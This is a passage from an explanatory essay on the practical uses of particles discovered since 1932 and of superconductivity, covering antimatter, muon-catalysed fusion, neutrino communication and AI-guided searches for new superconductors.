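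PET works because radioactive nuclei supply the positrons. The hospital needs a small accelerator to make the fluorine, but it doesn't have to create antimatter from energy or store it. Positrons from radioactive decay are common. A person weighing 80 kilograms emits about 180 an hour from the potassium in food, according to CERN's *Making antimatter*.

### Why antimatter fails as a fuel

Annihilation turns nearly all the mass involved into energy, while fusing deuterium with tritium turns only 0.4% of it. But there is no antimatter to mine, so it has to be made. The known forces conserve baryon number, so a collision that makes an antiproton must also make a new proton or neutron, which takes at least the energy of both masses. Annihilating the antiproton with another proton releases that same minimum, so even a perfect factory would only break even, and antimatter could at best store energy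 produced some other way.

Real antimatter factories are very inefficient. CERN fires protons with an energy of 26 billion eV (26 GeV) at a metal target, and about four in every million collisions produce an antiproton. Each antiproton therefore takes about 6.5 million GeV of beam energy, seven million times the energy in its mass. Including further losses in the accelerators and in capturing the antiprotons, CERN estimates that production takes about a billion times the energy the antimatter contains. CERN's *Can antimatter be used as an energy source?* gives a figure ten times higher. Even at the lower figure, a gram would take 2.5 × 10¹⁶ kilowatt-hours, roughly 800 years of current world electricity production.

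The output is tiny as well. CERN's *Antimatter* reports that its antiproton source delivers about 400 million an hour, of which experiments capture about 10%. A year of continuous running would deliver antiprotons containing about 500 joules, enough to run a 100-watt bulb for five seconds. The largest traps hold about a billion antiparticles, or 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and storing more is hard because particles with the same charge repel each other.

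A superintelligence could probably improve a great deal on CERN's antimatter source, because nobody designed it to produce energy cheaply. A team led by Los Alamos National Laboratory has proposed ways to streamline production, and the laboratory suggests that antimatter might replace conventional fuels, batteries and weapons in the distant future if there were a large, cheap supply. Spacecraft are the most plausible use, because a light battery could justify wasting a huge amount of energy on the ground. For most other uses, the risk of an explosion if the battery's trap failed would be hard to justify.

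### Seeing through rock with muons

A muon is 207 times as heavy as an electron. Cosmic rays make muons when they strike the upper atmosphere, and about one a minute passes through each square centimetre of ground. A muon at rest lasts 2.2 microseconds on average, but relativity slows the decay of fast ones enough for many to reach the surface. The strong force doesn't act on muons, and they are too heavy to lose much energy as radiation, so the most energetic can cross hundreds of metres of rock.

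Muon imaging works like an X-ray picture. A detector beside or beneath an object counts the muons arriving from each direction, and a higher count than expected means there is less material in the way. Luis Alvarez, an American physicist, used this method to search the pyramid of Khafre in the late 1960s and found no hidden chambers. In 2017 another team found a large void in the pyramid of Khufu. Muon detectors have also helped engineers locate melted fuel in the wrecked reactors at Fukushima.

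Industry is starting to take an interest. *Muon Imaging of Hydrotreatment Reactors* (2025) studies a system for imaging refinery vessels that remove sulphur from fuel. The catalyst in these vessels gradually degrades, and operators would like to look inside without stopping production. *Cosmic Rays as an Interdisciplinary Earth Observation Tool* (2026) describes feasibility studies for mineral exploration. These applications use muons directly, but they are small and depend on the free supply from cosmic rays. An image can take days or months because nobody can increase that supply.

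### How a muon catalyses fusion

Muons also make nuclei fuse at room temperature. An atom shrinks in proportion to the mass of the particle in orbit, so replacing its electron with a muon makes it about 200 times smaller. A muon can therefore bind two hydrogen nuclei much more closely than electrons do. *Muon-Catalyzed Nuclear Fusion* (Yin, Kou and Chen, 2026) gives the separation as about 280 femtometres (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres), compared with 74,000 in an ordinary hydrogen molecule. When they are about 280 femtometres apart, the nuclei tunnel through their mutual repulsion and fuse in about a trillionth of a second.

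Charles Frank worked out the idea of muon-catalyzed fusion in 1947. Ten years later Alvarez saw it happen in a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid hydrogen in which charged particles leave visible tracks (Read, 2010, *Muons, deuterium, and cold fusion*). It is unrelated to the tabletop "cold fusion" that two chemists announced in 1989 and other laboratories could not reliably reproduce.

The best fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, in which the process repeats like this:

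1. A nucleus captures the muon, and the electron leaves. If the muon starts on deuterium, it tends to move to tritium, which binds it about 48 eV more tightly.
2. The resulting atom is tiny and electrically neutral, so it can drift into a deuterium molecule and bind to one of the nuclei there. This is fastest when the energy of the collision matches an energy level of the new muonic molecule, so the rate depends strongly on temperature.
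3. The two nuclei fuse into helium and a neutron, releasing 17.6 MeV.
4. The muon usually escapes and starts again.

Physicists are still learning about the second step. AlphaGalileo's *Researchers directly observe muonic molecules critical to muon catalyzed fusion* reports that in April 2026 a Japanese-led group published the first direct observation of muonic molecules in these matching, or resonant, states. The group used pure deuterium and identified the molecules by their X-rays.

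### The energy sum

A full cycle takes about 4 nanoseconds, so a muon could complete about 550 cycles in its 2.2-microsecond lifetime if nothing interrupted it. But the helium nucleus, or alpha particle, has two positive charges and sometimes carries the muon away. *External-Field-Assisted Muon Reactivation in Muon-Catalyzed Fusion* (Kou and Chen, 2026) uses calculations in which this happens in 0.86% of fusions. As the helium slows down, collisions knock about a third of these muons free. The rest stay stuck until they decay, a loss physicists call alpha sticking.

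If *t* is the time per cycle, *τ* the muon's lifetime and *ω* the chance of its remaining stuck after each fusion, the average number of fusions per muon is

*N* = 1/(*t*/*τ* + *ω*).

With *t*/*τ* = 0.0018 and *ω* = 0.005, *N* is about 147, close to the measured record of about 150. An infinitely fast cycle would raise *N* only to 200, so sticking limits *N* more than the muon's short life does.

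150 fusions release 2.6 GeV, at 17.6 MeV each. Making a muon takes about 5 GeV, so the process returns about half the energy it needs (*Comprehensive study of muon-catalyzed nuclear reaction processes in the dtμ molecule*, 2021). Break-even would take 284 fusions per muon.

Only 0.106 GeV of the 5 GeV ends up as the muon's mass. An accelerator has to fire protons at a target to make pions, which decay into muons, and most of the energy goes into other particles and heat. Many muons also never reach the fuel. A better design might reduce these engineering losses.

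A power station would have to do much better than break even, because it loses energy when it turns heat into electricity to run its accelerator. Kou and Chen (2026), in *A Lawson-inspired Cycle-Closure Criterion for Deuterium–Tritium Muon-Catalyzed Fusion*, count 20.4 MeV per fusion, including the energy from reactions between the neutrons and a surrounding layer of lithium. With 40% efficiency and 5 GeV used to make each muon, the station would still need about 613 fusions per muon, four times the record.

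They also calculate that if each muon takes 5 GeV to produce, the sticking probability must be below 0.41% for the process to break even, before any conversion to electricity. Estimates from past experiments are between 0.45% and 0.57%, so speeding up the cycle could never be enough. If each muon took only 3 GeV, the limit would rise to 0.68%, and a faster cycle could in principle break even.

### Attempts to improve the yield since 2024

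The main experiment is MuFusE, which the American company Acceleron Fusion and its partners run at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. *The MuFusE Large-Volume Diamond Anvil Cell for Exploring Muon-Catalyzed Fusion* (Kalow, Hinchen and colleagues, 2026) describes its central part, a cell that squeezes deuterium and tritium between two diamonds 5 millimetres across. The cell reached 933 million pascals, over 9,000 times atmospheric pressure and three times the previous record for tritium, set in 1956.

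Squeezing the fuel helps because muons then meet nuclei sooner and stuck muons seem to come loose more often. Earlier experiments at high density measured sticking probabilities 10–50% below what standard theory predicts, and nobody is sure why. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) mentions another unexplained result, a very low sticking probability in tritium-rich fuel. So the limit on the yield might be less firm than the calculations suggest.

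MuFusE first compressed tritium in October 2024 and collected more data in 2025. In *Status of Muon-Catalyzed Fusion Experiments at PSI* (July 2026), Knaian reported the preliminary result that one compression had the fastest cycle yet seen in a mixture whose molecules had reached equilibrium. The record for fusions per muon has stood at 150 ± 20 since the 1980s, and he did not announce a new one.

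Acceleron is also trying to make muons with less energy. *Developing muon-catalyzed fusion as an abundant new source of energy* (Newburg, 2025) presents simulations of a muon source that would need 3 GeV per muon, and the company is using machine learning to refine the source's shape. It hopes to test for break-even at Brookhaven National Laboratory around 2030. The plan assumes 300 fusions per muon but also gives 300 as the limit set by sticking, so it makes no allowance for muons that decay before they stick. With the same sticking probability and a 4-nanosecond cycle, each muon would catalyze about 195 fusions. The plan therefore requires a much faster cycle as well as muons that take less energy to make.

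Other proposals exist only as calculations. Kou and Chen's external-field model uses X-rays to knock stuck muons free, raising the yield from 112.6 to 156.5 fusions per muon. The X-rays would have to deliver 72 million joules per square centimetre, and the model doesn't subtract the energy needed to make them. Yin and colleagues consider lining up the spins of the muons and nuclei to reduce sticking. Their optimistic case gives 292 fusions per muon, just enough to break even, but putting its sticking probability and cycle rate into their formula gives only 214. Their most extreme case assumes muons decay a third more slowly, which nobody knows how to achieve.

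Muon-catalysed fusion could be profitable without producing net energy. *Isotope Production in Muon-Catalyzed-Fusion Systems* (Parisi and Rutkowski, 2025) proposes using neutrons from the fusion reactions to turn radium into actinium-225, a scarce isotope that doctors are testing against cancer. Parisi and Rutkowski calculate that 10 grams of radium and a trillion muons a second could yield 20 milligrams a year, about 400 times the world supply in 2024. Today's best sources produce tens of millions of muons a second, so they would need to improve more than 20,000-fold. Both researchers work for Marathon Fusion, which could benefit from the idea.

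Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) describes research on such exotic atoms as thriving but predicts that it "won't solve the energy crisis". That is probably right for the near future. But among the uses of particles discovered since 1932, muon-catalyzed fusion is where a superintelligence might make the most difference. The shortfall is a factor of about two in heat or four in electricity, and it comes mostly from two problems in known physics, inefficient accelerators and a sticking probability that may depend on density.

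### Sending a message with neutrinos

Neutrinos have no trouble lasting long enough. Their difficulty is weak coupling, because they pass through a detector as easily as through the Earth.

Stancil, Adamson and colleagues (2012), in *Demonstration of Communication using Neutrinos*, sent the word "neutrino" over 1.035 kilometres at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago. The path included 240 metres of earth. An accelerator could fire a pulse of protons at a carbon target every 2.2 seconds, and the collisions made particles that decayed into neutrinos. The team encoded the word in binary by firing a pulse for each 1 and skipping one for each 0. A 170-ton detector at the other end picked up the signal.

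Each pulse contained over 20 trillion protons but produced only 0.81 detected events on average. The chance that a pulse produced none was e^(−0.81), or 44%, so nearly half of the 1s looked like 0s. The team had to add an error-correcting code and repeat the message. Two repetitions were enough to get 99% of the bits right, at a rate of 0.1 bits per second, so eight letters took about seven minutes.

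The most obvious use for neutrino communication is reaching submarines, because seawater blocks most radio waves. *Interstellar communication. IV. Benchmarking information carriers* (2017) estimates that even a slow neutrino link to a submarine would need 65 megawatts of electrical power. Navies already send messages to submerged submarines by very-low-frequency radio, which is slow but far cheaper. *Direct Neutrino Communication Through the Earth* (2026) simulates longer links and finds a possible role for them only where a direct path is valuable and ordinary relays are unavailable, obstructed or too slow to set up.

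Reactor monitoring is more practical because the reactor supplies the particles. The fragments of a split uranium nucleus have too many neutrons and undergo about six beta decays, each of which emits an antineutrino. A large power reactor emits more than 10²⁰ antineutrinos a second, and no shielding can hide them. In the 2000s, a detector containing less than a ton of liquid recorded several hundred a day about 25 metres from a reactor core at San Onofre in California, enough to tell whether the reactor was running. Over months the count also falls as plutonium replaces uranium in the fuel, which could help inspectors notice if someone removed plutonium for weapons. But inspectors already have cameras, seals and fuel records, so they have not adopted neutrino detectors for routine use.

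### Fusing bottom quarks

In 2017 physicists at the LHC discovered a particle containing two charm quarks, which are much heavier than the up and down quarks in ordinary matter. Its mass confirmed that heavy quarks bind each other very tightly. Karliner and Rosner pointed out in *Quark-level analogue of nuclear fusion with doubly-heavy baryons* (2017) that particles could therefore release energy by swapping quarks. If two particles that each contain one bottom, one up and one down quark collide, both bottom quarks can end up in the same particle, with the leftover light quarks forming a proton or neutron.

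| Heavy quark | Energy released by the reaction |
|---|---|
| Strange | −23 MeV (the reaction absorbs energy) |
| Charm | 12 MeV |
| Bottom | 138 ± 12 MeV (predicted) |

The figure for bottom quarks is about eight times the energy released by one deuterium–tritium fusion. The particles are also heavier, so the energy per kilogram is only about three times as high.

Karliner and Rosner call the ingredients stable "from the point of view of the strong interactions" because they last at least ten billion times longer than the reaction takes. But they are far too short-lived for engineering use. A particle with a bottom quark decays after about 1.5 picoseconds, in which time light travels about half a millimetre. For two of them to have a good chance of colliding before they decay, they would need to be packed to a density of several kilograms per cubic centimetre, many times the density at the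 centre of the Sun.

Fusing bottom quarks would not be a source of energy even if they lived longer. There are none to mine, so they would have to be made. The two particles have a combined mass equivalent to 11,239 MeV, so fusion would return only about 1% of the energy needed to make them, even in a perfectly efficient factory. The reaction also produces no new bottom quarks, so it can't sustain a chain reaction as fission can.

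### The Higgs boson

The Higgs boson, which physicists discovered at the LHC in 2012, is the extreme case. The Standard Model predicts a lifetime of about 1.6 × 10⁻²² seconds. A typical one decays before it has crossed the width of an atom, so nobody can collect Higgs bosons, aim them or store them. In a year of running, CERN uses roughly 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity and the LHC makes something like ten million Higgs bosons. Each one therefore takes about 100 kilowatt-hours to make, while its mass is equivalent to 20 billionths of a joule. Nobody has found a direct application for it or proposed a credible one.

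The Higgs field fills all of space and gives electrons their mass, so a technology that weakened it would change the size of atoms and much else. It would also need an enormous amount of energy. According to the Standard Model, removing the field from a region takes about *m*²*v*²/8 per unit volume in particle physicists' units, where *m* is the Higgs boson's mass (125 GeV) and *v* is the strength of the field (246 GeV). That is about 2.5 × 10⁴⁵ joules per cubic metre. Clearing a cubic femtometre, which is less than the volume of a proton, would take about a million times the energy of an LHC collision. Clearing a cubic millimetre would take as much energy as the Sun emits in about two centuries.

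### The case from spin-offs

Defenders of particle physics usually reply that its tools have been more useful than its particles. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web at CERN in 1989, and the laboratory gave the software away in 1993. More than 10,000 hospital machines accelerate electrons to make X-rays for treating cancer. Fast electrons also emit X-rays, called synchrotron light, when magnets bend their path. This was a nuisance to physicists who wanted higher energies, but other scientists now build rings just to make it, and use it to study proteins, batteries and new materials. Fermilab's Tevatron collider, which started up in 1983, needed so much superconducting wire that manufacturers learned to make it in bulk, which helped the makers of hospital MRI scanners.

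These are large benefits, but none of them depends on a particle discovered since 1932. Hospital accelerators and synchrotrons use electrons and X-rays, which physicists discovered in the 1890s.

It is also hard to tell how much would have happened without particle physics. The Internet and hypertext existed before the Web, and the University of Minnesota released a rival system, Gopher, in 1991. Something like the Web would probably have appeared within a few years, though perhaps not free of charge. Hospital accelerators owe much to wartime radar, which supplied their source of microwaves. Synchrotron light depended more clearly on particle physics, because it is hard to imagine anyone building the first electron synchrotrons except to study particles.

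Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016), in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, compared the LHC's costs up to 2025 with its benefits to scientists, students, companies and the public. They put the costs at about €13.5 billion and the benefits at €16.4 billion, and estimated a 90% chance that the benefits were larger.

| Benefit | Value (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| Higher earnings of students and young researchers | 5.5 |
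| Technology and skills gained by companies and others | 5.3 |
| Public's willingness to pay for the discoveries | 3.2 |
| Visits, websites and media | 2.1 |
| Scientific publications | 0.3 |

The calculation leaves out future applications of the discoveries because the researchers considered them unpredictable. CERN's planners have since used similar methods to argue for its proposed next collider, and the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) estimates the project's benefits at 24 billion Swiss francs.

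A return of €1.21 for each euro is respectable but not remarkable, and the study doesn't compare the LHC with other ways of spending the money. The two largest benefits come from giving talented young people and specialized companies very hard problems to solve. A fusion reactor, a space telescope or a large medical research programme would do that too, and might also produce something people could use directly. But another project would not have attracted some of the LHC's staff, and governments might not have spent the savings on research.

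The public's willingness to pay, estimated at €3.2 billion, is different because only particle physics could have found the Higgs boson. Without that sum, the LHC's estimated benefits would fall slightly short of its costs, so on these figures the collider was worth building only if people value knowing about the Higgs boson for its own sake.

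## Superconductivity

The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, when he cooled mercury to about 4 kelvin (K), or 4 degrees above absolute zero, and its electrical resistance vanished. A current in a ring of superconducting material keeps flowing without a battery. In 1933 two German physicists found that superconductors also push magnetic fields out of their interior, which zero resistance alone would not cause. Each material superconducts only below its own critical temperature, *T*c.

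Superconductivity needs no particles or forces beyond those in ordinary atoms, so it is emergent physics. Physicists still took 46 years to explain it, and hospitals now depend on it. A complete list of basic laws, like the one Carroll thinks we have for everyday matter, would not have revealed that it existed.

### How electrons pair up

John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published an explanation of superconductivity in 1957, now called BCS theory. Electrons repel each other, but in a metal they can also attract each other indirectly. A passing electron pulls the positive ions around it slightly closer together. The ions are heavy and respond slowly, so by the time they have bunched up, the electron is far away, and the extra positive charge attracts a second electron. Cooper had shown in 1956 that even a very weak attraction binds electrons in a cold metal into pairs.

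The pairs all share one quantum state. In an ordinary metal, defects and vibrations knock single electrons off course, which causes resistance. In a superconductor they would have to break a pair, which takes about a thousandth of an electronvolt, and well below *T*c there is too little heat to supply it. In the simplest version of the theory,

*kT*c ≈ 1.13 *ħω* e^(−1/*λ*),

where *ω* is a typical frequency of the ions' vibrations and *λ* is the strength of the attraction. If *ħω*/*k* is 300 K, a *λ* of 0.2 gives a *T*c of about 2 K and a *λ* of 0.3 gives about 12 K.

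### Why the equations did not reveal it

By about 1930 physicists had the equation that governs electrons and nuclei in a metal. Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman all tried to explain superconductivity with it and failed, even though they knew what result it had to produce.

One difficulty is that the effect is small. Pairing lowers the energy of a typical superconducting metal by only about 10⁻⁸ eV per electron, while the electrons' other energies are several eV. Nobody can solve the equation exactly for so many electrons, and an approximation with an error of one part in a million would miss the effect.

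Another difficulty is that the usual way of handling a weak force can't produce the formula for *T*c. Physicists start without the force and add corrections proportional to *λ*, *λ*², *λ*³ and so on. But every term in such an expansion of e^(−1/*λ*) is zero, so this method would never predict a superconductor, however many corrections someone calculated.

In 1950 two American groups found that mercury made of heavier isotopes has a slightly lower *T*c. This suggested that the vibrations of the ions were involved in superconductivity, since heavier ions vibrate more slowly.

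In 1962 Brian Josephson, a 22-year-old student at Cambridge, used the theory to predict that electron pairs should tunnel through a thin insulating barrier between two superconductors. Experimenters confirmed this within a year. Standards laboratories now use such junctions to define the volt, and they also serve as parts of quantum computers.

### The copper oxides

By the 1970s the highest known *T*c was 23 K, and many physicists thought the BCS mechanism could not produce superconductivity at much higher temperatures. Bernd Matthias, who had found hundreds of superconductors largely by trial and error, advised colleagues to avoid oxygen, magnetism and insulators. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found superconductivity at about 30 K in a copper oxide whose parent compound is a magnetic insulator. Chemists in France had already made similar compounds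 and reported that they conducted well, but had not cooled them enough to see superconductivity.

| Material | Year | Critical temperature at normal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1911 | 4 K |
| Niobium–germanium | 1973 | 23 K |
| Lanthanum barium copper oxide | 1986 | about 30 K |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide (YBCO) | 1987 | 93 K |
| Mercury-based copper oxide | 1993 | 133 K |
| Mercury-based copper oxide, treated under pressure | by 2026 | 151 K |

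YBCO was the first superconductor to work above 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which is much cheaper than liquid helium. A group at the University of Houston set the 151 K record. Two of its members explain in *How Close Are We to Superconductors That Are Actually Practical?* (Lee, 2026) that they create a better superconducting state under high pressure and preserve it after releasing the pressure.

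Physicists still disagree about what binds electrons into pairs in copper oxides. One debate concerns the pseudogap, a partial loss of available electron states that appears above *T*c. Some physicists thought it was an early stage of pairing. *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors* (McRae, 2026) describes new evidence that it competes with superconductivity. SciTechDaily's *40 Years of Superconductor Science Just Got Turned Upside Down* (2026) describes work at the University of Warwick suggesting that a copper oxide's structure may be limiting its superconductivity.

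Accidental discoveries like the one in Zurich are common in this field. *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (Albu Mustaf, K. P. and colleagues, 2025) reports that BCS theory did little to help anyone predict new superconductors, and lists six classes or materials that people found by chance. The nickel oxides on the list were not entirely chance finds, since physicists had investigated them because they resemble copper oxides. But the superconductivity of magnesium diboride was found by chance. Chemists had known the compound since the 1950s and laboratories could buy it, but nobody noticed until 2001 that it superconducts at 39 K. Its electrons pair in the ordinary BCS way, so a superintelligence with good methods of calculation could probably have discovered its superconductivity decades earlier.

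Albu Mustaf and colleagues give hydrogen-rich compounds as the exception. Hydrogen is the lightest element, so its atoms vibrate fast, and the formula allows a high *T*c. Theorists predicted in 2017 that a lanthanum hydride would superconduct near room temperature, and within two years experimenters measured a *T*c of about 250 K. However, the compound needs about 1.7 million times atmospheric pressure to superconduct.

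### Anderson and Dijkgraaf on what the laws leave open

Philip Anderson, an American physicist who had taught Josephson, explained why such surprises keep happening. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepts that the same basic laws control all matter and that physicists know them pretty well, except under extreme conditions. But he denies that being able to reduce everything to simple laws means being able to "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". He argues that large collections of particles have properties that need their own concepts, and that finding those concepts is as fundamental as particle physics.

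His main example is broken symmetry, in which a large system lacks a symmetry of the laws that govern it. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid that keeps turning inside out by tunnelling, so in its lowest energy state it points neither way, as the symmetry of the equations requires. Larger molecules, such as sugars, would take far longer than the age of the universe to turn into their mirror images, so in practice they are left-handed or right-handed, although the laws of electromagnetism are the same for left and right. A superconductor breaks a more abstract symmetry, involving the phase of the electrons' quantum wave.

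Anderson adds that the more particle physicists discover about the basic laws, "the less relevance they seem to have" to other sciences. Wilczek would agree, but Anderson's argument also supports the optimists, because it means that plenty of useful physics is left to find even when the basic laws are completely known. It doesn't show that a superintelligence couldn't deduce that physics. Anderson attributes the difficulty to scale and complexity, and the success with hydrides shows that theorists can sometimes overcome both once they understand the mechanism.

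The theoretical physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, goes further in Quanta Magazine's *Contemplating the End of Physics* (2020). He thinks science is turning from studying what exists to studying what could exist. Nature has produced only a small sample of the possible forms of matter. Physicists could choose a law and then design a material that obeys it. On this view, we know only a negligible fraction of the physics there is to discover.

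Woit (2020), in a blog post also titled *Contemplating the End of Physics*, reads this as an admission that the search for deeper laws has stalled. He suspects that AI will discover "laws of physics" only in Dijkgraaf's looser sense, and that they may not be interesting enough to be worth understanding. In the comments, the philosopher Tim Maudlin says that using known laws to build systems with chosen behaviour is usually called engineering. The computer scientist Peter Shor, objecting to another commenter's dismissal of such work, says that it contains a great deal of real science that nobody understands. Whether the work is called physics or engineering does not affect its industrial value, and a law that Woit finds uninteresting could still be worth billions.

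### Seventy years from mercury to the hospital

Kamerlingh Onnes saw the main application, strong magnets, almost at once. By 1913 he was discussing superconducting magnets of 10 tesla, several times stronger than those in most hospital scanners today. But his lead coils stopped superconducting in a field of about 0.05 tesla. In 1961 a team at Bell Labs found that niobium–tin, a compound Matthias's group had identified in 1954, could carry large currents at 8.8 tesla. Hospitals began using magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which needs a strong and very steady field, in the early 1980s. Tens of thousands of scanners now use superconducting magnets, nearly all of them wound with niobium–titanium wire and cooled to about 4 K.

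Customers have been slower to adopt copper oxides, even though they need less cooling. Engineers have laid superconducting power cables on Long Island (600 metres, in 2008), in Essen (1 kilometre, in 2014) and in Shanghai (1.2 kilometres, in 2021). These carry a lot of power through narrow spaces under cities, but ordinary cables are much cheaper wherever there is room for them.

YBCO is a brittle ceramic made of many small crystals, or grains. Its electron pairs have a quantum wave that varies with direction, and current passes poorly between grains that point different ways. A misalignment of about ten degrees can cut the current roughly tenfold. Manufacturers therefore grow a film of YBCO about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a metal tape, with the grains aligned along its whole length. *Generating is not discovering* (Inácio, 2026) gives a price of about $300 per kiloampere-metre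 in the conditions of a compact fusion magnet, compared with a target near $10. At $300, enough tape to carry 1,000 amperes for a kilometre costs $300,000.

Fusion companies buy the tape anyway because, at a fixed ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. Doubling the field gives sixteen times the power. In 2021, 34 years after the discovery of YBCO, Commonwealth Fusion Systems and MIT tested a 20-tesla magnet containing 267 kilometres of tape. No fusion plant yet supplies electricity, so even this use is commercially unproven.

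### What AI searches have found

AI can now propose superconductors with little computation. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of processor time and flagged 68,000 candidates. The team reports making and confirming four new superconductors, with critical temperatures of 2.5 to 6.5 K. Another candidate formed the right crystal but hardly superconducted, probably because its vanadium atoms are magnetic and break up the electron pairs that superconductivity requires.

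Making the predicted material is often harder than predicting it. *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors* (Prakash, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative model that was trained on two million crystals and produced 200,000 new ones. Screening left 773 with a calculated *T*c above 5 K, and the University of Florida team tried to make 18. Nine of the samples superconducted above 4.2 K, but X-ray measurements showed that the atoms had mostly mixed at random or separated into known compounds instead of forming the predicted crystals. The best sample, of niobium, tantalum and zirconium, reached 9.7 K, which was little advance because physicists already knew that alloys of niobium and zirconium superconduct at 8 to 11 K.

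| Material | Predicted *T*c | Measured *T*c | Did the predicted crystal form? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YRu₃B₂ | 3.4 K | 0.8 K | Yes | Albu Mustaf and colleagues |
| LuRu₃B₂ | 1.9 K | 0.95 K | Yes | Albu Mustaf and colleagues |
| Zr₃ScRe₈ | above 9 K | 6.5 K | Yes | Li and colleagues |
| Nb₂TaZr | 19.6 K | 9.7 K | No | Prakash and colleagues |
| Re₄TaZr | 18.7 K | 5.3 K | No | Prakash and colleagues |

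The measured temperatures are all lower than predicted, partly because the exponential in the standard formula for *T*c magnifies small errors in the coupling. For YRu₃B₂, later calculations by Albu Mustaf and colleagues gave a coupling only 8% above the value they inferred from experiment, but that difference raises the formula's *T*c by about 60%. A second group also reported superconductivity in this compound in *YRu3B2* (2025), so the discovery looks secure. The screening at first missed LuRu₃B₂ because calculations suggested its crystal might be unstable.

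The Florida group has since added a model that estimates how likely the atoms are to mix randomly (Valentini, Di Gianluca and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Experimentally Realizable Superconductors with Disorder-Aware Guided Diffusion*). In a separate experiment with 34 predicted compounds, 11 passed this test and were also predicted to be stable. Eight of those 11 formed as predicted, and none of the other 23 did. If these predictions were no better than chance, the odds of all eight successes falling among those 11 would be about one in 110,000. The new model also raised the share of structures that should be both ordered and superconducting above 5 K from 2.4% to 18.1%. However, the old method of swapping neighbouring elements in known metals still gave at least as many promising candidates, because it produced many more new compounds.

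Every confirmed new material in the table has a lower critical temperature (*T*c) than lead, whose *T*c is 7.2 K. This shows where current methods are weak, though it is a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do. The methods learn from calculations of ordinary BCS pairing, which Li and colleagues say are inadequate for copper oxides. When Prakash and colleagues asked their model for materials with a *T*c of 110 K, which was outside its training data, it kept producing materials with a low *T*c.

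Other predictions are more spectacular but unconfirmed. *AI-Driven Discovery of High-Temperature Superconductors via Materials Genome Initiative and High-Throughput Screening* (2025) lists 24 plutonium compounds that should superconduct above 50 K, though plutonium is too hazardous for most factories to use. DEARDAO DeSci Collaborative Team and Ding (2026), in *AI-Guided Computational Design of a Room-Temperature, Ambient-Pressure Superconductor Candidate*, describe "Grokene", a material derived from graphene, with a calculated *T*c above 300 K. Their own calculation falls to about 120 K for a single layer, and nobody has made the material.

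Searches for other materials have had similar problems. Google DeepMind's GNoME project announced 2.2 million predicted crystals in 2023, and researchers at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, claimed to have made 43 new compounds. According to Inácio, critics found that about two thirds of A-Lab's compounds were probably known materials with disordered atoms, and Nature published a correction in January 2026. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven language models looked for insulators that could carry heat out of stacked computer chips. They averaged between 1.3 and 4 computed discoveries per run, but only one of the materials had a plausible recipe.

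Periodic Labs, an American company whose founders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is trying to fix this by running its own laboratory. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, the company has raised $300 million and its guiding goal is a high-temperature superconductor. Its co-founder Liam Fedus argues in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) that published papers leave out crucial details and almost never report failures, so a model trained only on them gets a distorted picture. In September 2026 the company released its first model, which interprets X-ray measurements of crystals, but it has not yet announced a new high-temperature superconductor.

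### LK-99

In July 2023 a group in South Korea claimed that LK-99, a lead compound containing some copper, superconducts at normal pressure up to about 127 °C. The group's main evidence was a sharp drop in resistance near 104 °C and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet. The recipe needed only common ingredients and a furnace, so laboratories around the world started making LK-99 within days.

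Excitement grew when a theorist in California calculated that LK-99 could have electron states like those in some high-temperature superconductors. But these states required the copper atoms to sit in positions that, by the same calculation, were not the most stable.

The drop in resistance came from copper sulphide, an impurity that the recipe produces. Copper sulphide changes its crystal structure at about 104 °C and then conducts very differently. Ordinary magnetism explained the floating, since the sample kept one edge on the magnet, and a material can do that without being a superconductor. A group in Stuttgart then grew pure crystals of LK-99, which turned out to be transparent insulators, and the episode ended after about a month.

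To be convincing, a claim of superconductivity must show zero resistance and the expulsion of magnetic fields in the same well-identified material, and other groups must reproduce it. The claim about LK-99 failed quickly because the material was easy to make. Claims that rely on tiny samples squeezed in a diamond press last longer, and Nature took nearly two years to retract one it published in October 2020. Naru News' *What is superconductivity?*, updated in late November 2026, states that nobody has yet confirmed superconductivity at room temperature.

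### What a room-temperature superconductor would change

No known law forbids a room-temperature superconductor, and lanthanum hydride superconducts within about 50 degrees of room temperature. If such a material were cheap and easy to make into wire, hospitals could run MRI scanners without liquid helium, and engineers could build lighter motors, generators and magnetic trains. Superconducting wires would not produce energy, and using them throughout a power grid could save at most the 5–10% or so of electricity that grids lose.

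A high *T*c alone would not make a superconductor useful. The Pennsylvania State University materials scientist Zi-Kui Liu, quoted by Lee, says that a useful material must also be stable near normal pressure, carry large currents in strong fields, survive handling and be affordable to manufacture. The current a superconductor can carry falls to zero as its temperature rises to *T*c, so engineers cool the YBCO tape in fusion magnets to about 20 K, well below its *T*c of about 90 K. A material with a *T*c of 300 K would therefore carry almost no current on a warm day, and engineers would probably still cool it for use in powerful magnets.

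Most superconducting quantum computers would still need cooling too. They store information in energy differences of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ eV, and random thermal energy at room temperature is over a thousand times larger. Hanyu Liu, a physicist at Jilin University also quoted by Lee, thinks a room-temperature superconductor for consumer electronics is unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. He expects wider use of nitrogen-cooled materials in power grids first.

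## What separated the discoveries that were used from the rest

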